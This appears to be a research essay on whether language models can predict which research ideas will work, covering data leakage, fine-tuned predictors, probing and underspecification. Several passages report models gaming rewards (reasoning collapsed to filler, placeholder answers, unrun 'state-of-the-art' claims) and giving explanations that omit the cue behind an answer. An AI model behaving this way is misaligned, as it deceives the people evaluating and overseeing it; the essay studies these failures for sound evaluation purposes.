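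A model's stated knowledge cutoff can be unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked for the date in 2023 on which the American and Chinese presidents met, its answer was that it knew of no meeting. When the instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a November visit, but Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The safest limit is the model's release date.

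Authors often post a preprint months before the conference. If Wen and colleagues dated papers by the conference, some of the "new" ideas in their idea pairs could have been online before June 2024.

Searches can also leak later information, even when they are limited to old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, but the city's virology institute still featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic. The search engine had ranked old pages using later knowledge. Wen and colleagues' agent also uses a modern search engine, and it downloads whole papers. If it fetched the latest version of a preprint from early 2024, that version could contain comparisons added later. The 33 unpublished ideas are the best protection against all these leaks, because nobody had released their results.

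Mule and colleagues argue that memorisation is implausible because a model would have to store a huge number of pairwise outcomes. But it would only need to store each method's score. Forty scores determine the winner in all 780 pairs among forty methods, and many of the pairs in their study come from benchmarks such as MBPP and WinoGrande, whose scores appear in a great many papers. The model would still have to identify each method from a description without its name. A better argument against memorisation is that GPT-5 did much worse on the same pairs, although it has presumably memorised far more of the literature than an eight-billion-parameter model.

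Paleka and colleagues also describe logical leakage, in which the way someone chose a question gives away its answer. Suppose a time traveller from 2035, who knows the answer, asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2040. Questions written from news reports have a similar flaw, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one set of such questions, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

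Published comparisons also leak their outcomes in this way, because the existence of a paper about a new method is evidence that the method did well. Testing on later papers doesn't remove this selection effect.

### Datasets built by running the experiments

Researchers can avoid this filter by running every experiment themselves and keeping the failures. Until recently this was too expensive on a large scale, but AI agents can now write and run the programs. Zheng and colleagues took their pairs from programs written by two such agents, and experts reduced the share of the most common methods so that no single approach would dominate.

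Bansal and colleagues had three language models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight machine learning tasks, and tested every change. They asked for improvements in half of the cases, and in the other half for changes that would worsen the score but that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith. After they removed failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 ideas remained.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the five models that Bansal and colleagues tested, getting the direction right for 82% of the ideas. Its predicted changes in score had an $R^2$ of 0.49, which means that the actual changes accounted for about half of the variation in its predictions. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues show that when a predictor ranks many ideas, its top choice improves on the average idea by, on average, $\sqrt{R^2}$ times as much as the best idea does.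 This fraction is $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.70$ for Opus 5.5 and 0.36 for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five. All five models underestimated large changes. Because they ran each idea only once, the changes that Bansal and colleagues measured include some unpredictable noise.

These data have no publication filter, but the proposers were asked for both improvements and harmful changes, so the intention behind each idea is a cue to its result. The changes meant as improvements raised the score 88% of the time when they came from Claude Fable 5.1, 62% when they came from GPT-6 Astra and 52% when they came from Kimi K3. The changes meant to do harm raised it 15%, 15% and 27% of the time, respectively. A predictor that only recognised the intention would therefore get the direction right about 74% of the time. Two of the five models were less accurate than that and three were more accurate. Bansal and colleagues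 told the proposers not to hint at the direction, so the intention should be hard to recognise. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of request would show how much this cue matters.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested transfer more directly. They collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine research environments. Each environment is a fixed starting point, such as a recipe for training a particular small language model, and each record describes a change to that starting point and the measured effect. Claude Opus 5 then ranked new changes by their expected effect, given either no records, records from the same environment, or records only from other environments.

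They compared it with a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the most similar past changes and predicts a similar effect. The table gives average Spearman correlations between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The two columns use different sets of environments, so they are best read separately.

| Method | Records from the same environment | Records from other environments |
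|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Nearest-neighbour rule | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Within an environment, where similarity is a useful guide, the rule beat the unaided language model in four of five cases, but in a new environment it did worse every time. In one example, the rule predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser (a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters) would improve the result because it had usually helped elsewhere. The new environment already used Muon, and the change made the result worse. Claude predicted this correctly without any records.

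The similarity rule behaved as a spurious feature should when the source of ideas changes. It seemed sound until Wang and colleagues applied it to environments where the same change had a different effect. But Claude's predictions improved with records from elsewhere, so it must have learned something more general from them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures whether a model's choices lead to better research, instead of scoring its predictions. Twenty language models and 24 human experts directed research on eight unreleased tasks. They only decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best human attempt with 2.3 times less computing time, although the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. A model can't do well on these tasks by recognising which idea sounds like a successful paper.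 But it sees the results of each experiment before choosing the next, so it can recover from bad predictions, and the score doesn't show how accurate its first guesses were.

Foster and colleagues used their predictor in a research agent to choose which candidate programs to run. The agent's average normalised score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments.

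### Repeating these tests with fine-tuned predictors

All of these tests on executed experiments used language models that had not been fine-tuned on outcomes. They show that current models have some ability to predict what works, but they don't show what a model learns from training on thousands of winner labels.

An exception is *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written and run, more than half of which had crashed. The model predicts what a program will print, including any error messages and its final score, from the program's code and a summary of the data.

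Ko and colleagues also included baselines that use the training records without any model. Copying the output of the most similar past program matched the real output 28.0% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the fine-tuned model's prediction. The baselines came closer to the model when predicting only the final score. Giving a typical score for the task came within 5% of the true value for 55.2% of programs, compared with 78.1% for the model. Knowing a task's usual results is therefore enough to reproduce much of the apparent skill at predicting scores.

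The fine-tuned model scored 77.9% on new programs for 17 tasks in its training data, but only 53.3% on three tasks that were not. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this fine-tuning, scored 41.1% on the familiar tasks and 42.1% on the unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar tasks were probably not much harder. The fine-tuned model's lead shrank from about 37 points to 11, which means that most, but not all, of its gain was specific to the tasks it had trained on.

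The same comparison would be informative for the predictors of research ideas. Researchers could give GPT-4.1 pairs of ideas that somebody had already run, both before and after fine-tuning it on conference papers. Bansal and colleagues' data would suit this well. Each of their 24 search trees has four changes to the starting program and two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. That gives ten pairs per tree with a common starting point, or up to 240 in all. The two ideas in such a pair have the same age and the same author, and neither is an established baseline. Keeping only pairs in which both ideas came from the same kind of request would also remove intention as a cue.

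The difference in accuracy between the two versions of the model would matter more than the absolute accuracy, since these pairs may be easier or harder than conference pairs. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 26 points on conference papers. If it still added 10 or 15 points here, the model would have learned something that doesn't depend on publication or on telling old methods from new ones. If it added nothing, the model may have learned only how published comparisons tend to turn out. The unfamiliar format could also explain that result, because a small change to a program looks very different from a summary of a conference paper. Fine-tuning a third version on executed experiments from other tasks would help separate these explanations.

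## Asking the predictor for reasons and looking inside it

The most accurate predictors give only an answer, so researchers have to guess which cues to test instead of reading what the predictor relies on in its explanation. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, it reached 77% accuracy with bare labels but about 48% with its own written reasoning. They list the lack of reasons as a limitation and call the system a "black-box".

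### Reasoning trained by rewarding answers

Mule and colleagues came closer to getting both accuracy and reasons. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a small set of written arguments, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs of methods. For one version, the arguments covered 170 pairs whose two methods appear in the same paper, and came from that paper's explanation of the result. For another, GPT-5 wrote arguments for 2,125 pairs, and Mule and colleagues kept the 1,369 that ended in the right answer.

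The model learned little about picking winners from the arguments alone, since the two versions scored 37.5% and 25.5% at this stage. Reinforcement learning then raised their scores to about 71% and 69%. The model earned three points for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one. It could also gain or lose one point depending on whether it marked off a section for reasoning and labelled its answer. The reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound, or even on whether the section contained any.

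A version that skipped the written arguments and went straight to reinforcement learning exploited this. After more than 20,000 training steps, its outputs became very long and its reward dropped. They then shrank to nine tokens (words or pieces of words), just enough for the format and the answer, and the reward recovered. When Mule and colleagues penalised outputs shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before answering. They report 72.7% accuracy for this version, slightly more than for the versions that wrote coherent arguments. Qwen3-8B can evidently reach this accuracy without a written argument, so the other versions' arguments may contribute little to their answers.

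The version trained with Dr. GRPO, which also scored about 71%, gradually shortened its reasoning. It often gave superficial justifications, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contain no dates. The model may have inferred the ideas' ages, or it may have learned a stock phrase. Its recency gap was only 3 points, while the DAPO version, which wrote coherent arguments, had a gap of 18 points. Someone who judged the two models by their stated reasons would probably have suspected the wrong one of relying on recency. Comparing the gap on pairs where the reasoning cites recency with the gap on other pairs would show whether the model relies more on recency when it cites it.

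### When stated reasons leave out the cause

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led to the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a cue to the input. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six language models to pick the better of two texts and give a short reason. One text was labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, and the researchers then swapped the labels. Across 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer label, but none of its reasons mentioned the date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, also without any mention of the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons for factual answers but only 5% for creative writing, although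 its choices shifted by about 30 points in both cases. These are older models and the labels were explicit, but a model can prefer texts labelled as newer without mentioning their age.

Models that reason at length before answering disclose more about what influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of these cases the model mentioned the hint only in its preliminary reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't mention the hint anywhere. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that all 15 models it tested were less likely to state that they were following a preference when the prompt only implied it. An outcome predictor has to infer a method's age, which likewise makes it less likely to disclose that it used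 the age.

A model may also settle on its answer before it writes its reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained classifiers to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal state partway through its reasoning. On questions that mainly required recall, the classifiers could do this almost from the start, long before a second language model could tell the answer from the text. On difficult science questions, the classifiers and the second model improved at a similar pace for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that it was using the written steps to reach its answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied decisions about whether to use a tool, and could sometimes read the decision from the internal state before the model wrote anything. When they altered that state to push the decision the other way, it changed in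 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

An argument that omits a cue can still be useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) notes that written steps can influence an answer while omitting a crucial part of the decision. For example, a predictor might correctly attribute a win to a large pretrained model without mentioning that the predictor also favours whatever looks new.

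Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its argument by changing the argument. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. Mule and colleagues don't report such a test of their DAPO version, but researchers could delete its argument and force an immediate answer, or insert an argument for the other idea. If the model still scored 71% without its argument, readers would have little reason to treat the argument as an explanation.

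### Reading the date from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for a cue inside the model. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as which of two ideas is newer, from these activations.

To build one for publication dates, researchers would run the fine-tuned predictor on pairs from different years and record the activations $x$ just before it answers. They would average these over the pairs in which the first idea is newer, and separately over the pairs in which the second is newer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

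$$w = \mu_{\text{first newer}} - \mu_{\text{second newer}}$$

For a new pair, the probe computes $w \cdot x$, and a high value means that the first idea is probably newer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses this kind of probe to read a model's yes-or-no answer before its reasoning begins.

The probe could easily detect the predictor's choice instead of the ideas' relative age, because the activations just before the answer also contain that choice, which is correlated with age. From its accuracy on Mule and colleagues' test set, the directly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B must have picked the newer idea in about 70% of the pairs from different years. A probe that detected only the model's choice would therefore identify the newer idea in about 70% of those pairs. To prevent this, researchers could use equal numbers of pairs in which the model picked the newer idea and pairs in which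 it picked the older one, so that the choice alone would give only 50% accuracy.

The probe also needs to be compared with simpler classifiers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes that predict who wrote a text with classifiers that use short sequences of letters or words, 14 surface statistics such as text length, or the model's representation of each word before any processing. If word counts predicted a method's age as well as the probe did, the probe's success would show little about what the predictor had computed. A probe of the untuned Qwen3-8B would show whether the information was there before fine-tuning.

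Even a nearly perfect probe shows only that the predictor represents the date, not that it uses the date to make its prediction. A model trained on a large part of the scientific literature probably represents many facts about a method that don't affect its prediction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing produced a rich catalogue of information in models, and advise care in drawing conclusions from such findings.

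### Removing the date

To test whether the predictor uses the date, researchers can remove that direction from the activations and let the model finish its computation. With $m$ as the average activation, the edited version is

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - m)}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

The probe now gives every pair the same score, so its score no longer indicates which idea is newer. The rest of the activation is unchanged.

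The recency gap would be more informative than overall accuracy. If, after the edit, the directly fine-tuned model guessed wherever it had previously followed the date, its accuracy on pairs from different years would fall by only about three points, but the gap would disappear. Accuracy on pairs from the same year should stay near 65%, and a large drop would suggest that the edit had damaged something else.

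*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also recommends comparing the edit with the removal of random directions, and restoring the removed information to see whether performance recovers. With an older removal method, removing random directions affected performance more than the intended edit did in two of three cases. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, two newer methods that remove the target information more precisely.

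The result could still mislead in either direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may have several routes to the same answer, so removing a feature it really uses may change nothing. An edit can also change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

The direction that separates new ideas from old ones may partly represent a real advantage, such as the use of a large pretrained model. Removing it would then remove information about that advantage as well as about the date, and a fall in accuracy wouldn't show which the predictor had relied on. Building the probe from pairs in which both ideas use similar components would reduce this overlap, but it would leave fewer pairs to learn from.

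### Finding cues in reward models

A probe requires researchers to name the cue first. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into nameable features, so it can suggest cues that nobody has named yet. Movva and colleagues used the same tool to find nameable features in people's preferences.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, applied sparse autoencoders to six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. They created 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one with formatting such as headings and bold type and the other in plain text. They selected the ten features that responded most strongly and reliably to the formatting. One responded to the asterisks that mark bold type. They set all ten features to zero and tested the reward models on choosing the correct answer. The table shows averages over the six models.

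| Which answer has the better formatting | Original models | Ten features removed |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The first and last rows correspond to supported and unsupported subsets. The edit reduced the gap between them from 42 points to 30, a drop of less than a third. The remaining gap may come from formatting features outside the top ten, or from other differences in style.

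Sun and colleagues also replaced each activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that this mixes the effect of removing a feature with the effect of the approximation error. Adding the error back would separate the two effects. The nearly unchanged middle row suggests the approximation did little general damage.

As an alternative to sparse features, Sun and colleagues tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the activations. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that sparse features are necessary. But this was a weak comparison, because subtracting the same amount from both kinds of answer doesn't directly remove the difference between them. The projection used for the date test would be a fairer one. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on the separate task of controlling a model's output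 language, a simple direction scored 84.5 and sparse features scored 42.3, though the two methods also used different layers.

Naming a feature correctly can also be hard. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) looks for features of good reasoning by comparing 1,000 high-reward answers with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward answers were longer, so a feature that separates the groups might represent length or completeness instead of good reasoning.

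*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) combined probes with interventions to study how language models weigh conflicting sources. One source supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. All six models recognised this confidence interval error at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. But when they weighed the source against three others, impossible statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

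In two open models, probes could distinguish suitable methodology from unsuitable technical jargon, even on a subject they hadn't been trained on (AUC 0.83 and 0.92). They couldn't distinguish valid numbers from impossible ones in the same setting (0.52 and 0.56), although they could when the claim appeared alone. Pradhan and Goley then scrambled the description of the source's methods inside the model and restored it one layer at a time, which confirmed that the description influenced the estimate. This closely parallels the worry about outcome predictors, because the models responded to the language of sound research without checking its substance.

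It is unclear whether anyone has used these tools on an outcome predictor. Wen and colleagues don't report doing so, and Mule and colleagues analyse their models' answers, written reasoning and confidence. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1's parameters, so outsiders can't inspect its activations. But they could fine-tune Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B on Mule and colleagues' public dataset and run the date test.

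Searching for cues that no one has named would take more work. Sun and colleagues found that existing sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B described the fine-tuned reward models well only in the first ten layers. That was enough to detect formatting, which showed up mostly in layers 1 to 3. A method's apparent age depends on combining information across its description, so it probably emerges in later layers, and researchers would have to train new autoencoders on the predictor itself.

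## Why passing every check leaves the question open

Wen and colleagues checked their system for hundreds of possible cues and still wrote that they "cannot rule out the possible reliance on spurious features". Strictly speaking, no number of test pairs could rule it out for any predictor, even one that judged methods perfectly. The practical question is how much reliance could remain undetected after the checks, which depends on the ideas the predictor will have to judge.

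### Two rules that fit the same pairs

Suppose the winners in a small test set fit two rules. A substance rule picks the method that checks its own answers, and a cue rule picks the newer method.

| Pair | Method A | Method B | Substance rule | Cue rule | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021, no checking | 2023, checks its answers | B | B | B |
| 2 | 2024, checks its answers | 2022, no checking | A | A | A |
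| 3 | 2020, no checking | 2022, checks its answers | B | B | B |
| New | 2024, no checking | 2022, checks its answers | B | A | Unknown until someone runs both |

Both rules score 100% on the first three pairs, and they would score the same on a thousand more pairs of that kind. They make different predictions on the new pair because its older method is the one that checks its answers.

A varied test set will contain many such pairs, but it can't rule out every alternative rule. Any ten pairs outside the test set have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, all compatible with the same answers on the test set. Most of the corresponding rules would be absurd, and training is unlikely to produce them, but that judgment rests on knowledge of how models learn, not on the test results. The past successes of human experts also fit more than one rule.

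The one exception is when the input contains no information about a feature, because the predictor then can't use it. If every description had exactly the same length, for example, length could not affect the answer. Lab names can also be removed, but a method's age can't, because it can be inferred from the method's components.

Each stress test also covers only the cue that somebody named. Cues can combine, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. The 289 hypotheses that Wen and colleagues tested one by one form 41,616 pairs of hypotheses. Eleven yes-or-no cues are enough to divide idea pairs into 2,048 groups, which is more than the number of test pairs. A predictor might favour complex methods on new benchmarks and simple ones on old benchmarks. If both kinds of benchmark were equally common, a test for complexity alone would find no gap. (Partial-input baselines can miss combinations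 for a similar reason.)

Small effects are also hard to tell from sampling noise. The margin of error on a single gap is about four points in Wen and colleagues' test set, and reducing it to one point would take about 27,000 pairs. A predictor could follow ten unrelated cues, each on a separate 3% of pairs. It would usually pass the test for each cue, although together the cues would determine 30% of its answers. Adding up the ten gaps would reveal the problem, since the total would be about 30 points with a margin of error of 13, but someone would have to name all ten cues first.

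Cues that matter in context, such as recency, raise a different difficulty, because a good predictor should make some use of them. Suppose the components of two methods favour the older one by odds of 3 to 2. In the test set of Mule and colleagues, the newer idea wins 72% of the pairs from different years, or odds of 18 to 7. Combined, these give odds of 12 to 7 for the newer method, so the predictor should pick it. But if newer ideas won only half the time among a research group's own proposals, the predictor should pick the older method there. Test pairs from leaderboards can show how much weight the date deserves on leaderboards, but not among proposals that nobody has run.

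### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

These alternatives matter because training often doesn't produce the same rule each time, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. If those predictors behave differently on data from other sources, the test scores won't show which kind the procedure has returned.

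They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong behaviour scores best on the data. One model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks improved predictions on the test images, so any predictor that did as well as possible on those images had to use them. Recency on leaderboards is partly like this. With underspecification, different behaviours score equally well on the data, and something arbitrary determines which one the model learns. Often this is the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the training examples.

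A simple model of an epidemic makes the problem easy to see. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which each infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. With $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$, infections grow by 0.3 per day. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$, they also grow by 0.3 per day, so the early case counts fit both versions equally well. But in the first version infections peak at about 3% of the population, and in the second at about 40%. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, equally good fits gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

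They found the same pattern in trained networks. Fifty copies of one image classifier, which differed only in their random seed, classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Even on ordinary photographs, two copies disagreed on an average of 16%.

Their most relevant experiment for outcome predictors tested whether language models use gender stereotypes as a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. Each model then rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions.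 The correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and performance on the ordinary test was a poor guide to which ones did.

Later work suggests that fine-tuning larger models can be just as unpredictable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that changing the seed noticeably affects both a language model's accuracy and its answers to individual questions. Two outcome predictors that each scored 77% could disagree on up to 46% of the pairs if they were never wrong on the same pair.

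*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, again with only the seed changed. All three models reasoned in Greek and at similar length, but the share of questions that a model never answered in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy also varied between the runs, by more than it had with any change to the data or training recipe, so they are not a clean example of models with equal accuracy behaving differently.

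In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes. They found that training went mostly the same way regardless of seed, with a few outliers. But they studied only pretraining, and their largest model had 410 million parameters, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning on a few thousand idea pairs would be equally stable.

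The DAPO and Dr. GRPO versions of Mule and colleagues' model are equally accurate, but their recency gaps are 18 and 3 points, respectively. Changing the training algorithm is a bigger change than changing the seed, but no one could have told from accuracy alone which model relied on the date.

A direct test would be to fine-tune Qwen3-8B ten times on their public data, changing only the seed, and run every stress test on each copy. If the recency gap stayed near 15 points, the data would be the likely cause, and only different data would remove it. If the gap varied widely, a team could keep the copy with the smallest one, preferably after checking that its gap is also small on fresh pairs. A team that updates its predictor every year would also have to repeat the checks after each update, since the new copy might have learned a different rule.

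### What a passed check is still worth

The stress tests are still useful because each can limit how much a model might rely on the cue it tests, even though no test can exclude every cue. At the upper end of the 95% interval for its recency gap, the directly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B would follow the date on 23% of pairs. In the simple model of cue-following, it would then lose about five points of accuracy if newer ideas won only half the time. That loss would matter, but the predictor would still be useful.

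A predictor that relies on spurious features can also be useful for filtering ideas, as long as it chooses better than the method the research group would otherwise use, on the ideas the group actually has. That method may be a panel of experts, who did no better than chance in Wen and colleagues' study and rely on misleading cues of their own.

This is a good reply, and it may be sufficient for a group that occasionally uses the predictor to decide which of its own ideas to try first. But the reply depends on the ideas staying similar to the ones in the tests. They probably won't if a program writes the ideas and uses the predictor to choose which ones to keep.

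### When the predictor chooses among many ideas

Wen and colleagues suggest that their system could pick among the ideas that a language model generates, or serve as the reward for training one. Mule and colleagues also propose their predictors as reward models for AI agents, though they acknowledge that they haven't measured how well the predictors work in generating ideas.

Suppose that a predictor scores each idea as

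$$\text{score} = 0.9 \times \text{substance} + 0.436 \times \text{cue}$$

where substance and cue are independent and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is a good predictor. It would put 85.6% of random pairs in the right order, well above the 77% of the real ones. The best of 100 ideas by score has an expected score of about 2.5, and its expected substance is 0.9 × 2.5, or about 2.3. A perfect judge would get 2.5.

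Now suppose that the generator starts to produce ideas in which the cue varies more, for example because it has learned to load some of them with fashionable components. If the cue's standard deviation is $k$ instead of 1, the expected substance of the top idea is

$$2.51 \times \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.436^2\,k^2}}$$

| Spread of the cue ($k$) | Score of the top idea | Substance of the top idea | Pairs in the right order |
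|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 85.6% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 75.5% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 62.5% |

With a cue that varies five times as much, the top idea's score more than doubles while its substance falls by more than half. The predictor itself hasn't changed. Anyone who watched only the scores would think the generator was improving. The filter is still better than a random choice, which would give an expected substance of 0, but it has lost most of its value. (Raising the cue by the same amount in every idea would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same.)

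The original stress test might not have given a warning. At $k = 1$, this predictor is right on all pairs where the cue favours the better idea and on 71% of pairs where it favours the worse one. Wen and colleagues' threshold is 15 points below overall accuracy, or 70.6% here, so the predictor would narrowly pass the test for this cue.

Reinforcement learning can push a generator much further in this direction than picking the best of a hundred ideas. It rewards whatever raises the score, and adding a fashionable component is usually easier than inventing a better method. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a shift in the data, because training moves the generator towards outputs that the reward model's training examples hardly cover. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) adds that a limited set of preferences can't distinguish the right reward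 from wrong ones that fit the same examples. A cue that hardly mattered among published ideas can therefore become important among generated ones.

Accuracy on a test set is not a good measure of a reward model's usefulness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a perfectly accurate reward model did worse than less accurate ones when it gave nearly the same score to everything the generator wrote, because the generator then had too little to learn from.

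### What idea generators have learned from imperfect judges

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Mule and colleagues trained a generator against their predictor, but other teams have done something similar with other judges. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer research questions taken from published papers. Another language model rewarded an answer if it matched the main idea in the paper's abstract. During development, the generator learned to write ideas that were overlong, vague, or very specific but irrelevant.

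It also sometimes wrote a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the real abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, compared its own suggestion with the abstract and gave the reward. Anyone listing cues in advance would probably have missed this one.

Salimi and colleagues tested more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions before replacing the single judge with several models that debate each answer. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, precision (the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward) rose from 0.85 with the single judge to 1.00 with the final system. But they had used the same examples to compare designs, so the perfect score may be partly luck. Even on fresh examples, finding no errors among 100 rewarded ideas would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. A generator that produces thousands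 of ideas during training has many chances to find the remaining errors and repeat whatever earned the reward.

The most thoroughly tested judge of research ideas predicts citations, not experimental results. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models called Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, and the model had to pick the one with more citations. The table gives the swap-consistent accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter version.

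| Test of the 30-billion-parameter version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores instead of citations | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Tong and colleagues also tested it on 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist was linked to both papers, and on 245 pairs about very similar topics. The two main models' accuracy on these sets improved by 8 to 12 points, which is good evidence that they learned more in training than to recognise famous authors or popular fields. But a confident abstract or a fashionable method could raise citations, review scores and online attention alike, so success on all three doesn't show that the model judges whether an idea works.

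Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a generator, called Scientific Thinker. The generator wrote eight ideas at a time, and each idea's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Three strong language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas to the original's in 81.5% of cases. When the team used a judge without the citation training, the figure was still 73.0%. About three quarters of the gain over 50% therefore didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations.

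The evaluation shares a weakness with the training. The three evaluators had the same instructions as the judge, to predict which of two abstracts would get more citations. If language models share preferences about abstracts, the generator could learn to satisfy them, and the evaluators would tend to pick its abstracts. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas in experiments.

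In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue that this set-up is sensitive to surface cues, such as the phrasing of results or the popularity of a topic. (Two of the three also worked on Mule and colleagues' predictor.) Their own reward model takes a research goal and an idea, without the results, and assigns the idea to one of five citation levels. It chose the correct level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. However, each goal comes from a single paper, so the model could still learn which goals are popular. Training it on the goals alone would show how much of its accuracy comes from the goals' popularity. This popularity matters less when the model is used to reward an idea generator, because each idea is compared only with others for the same goal.

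Kale and colleagues also trained the reward model and the generator on different papers, to reduce the risk of exploiting memorised examples. This can't protect against a general cue, which the reward model would apply to any text. One idea they print from their trained generator, a method for detecting fake faces, includes the claim that it achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had run it. The original generator's idea for the same goal included no benchmark claims.

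They find that training made the ideas more specific, with named modules and more engineering detail, and that language models judged these ideas more impactful. The added detail may be a real improvement, but it also resembles a cue that Wen and colleagues identified. Their system was right on only 62% of pairs in which the winner was not the more specialised idea with more detailed mechanisms. A generator trained to score well on that system might learn to add specialised mechanisms whether or not they help.

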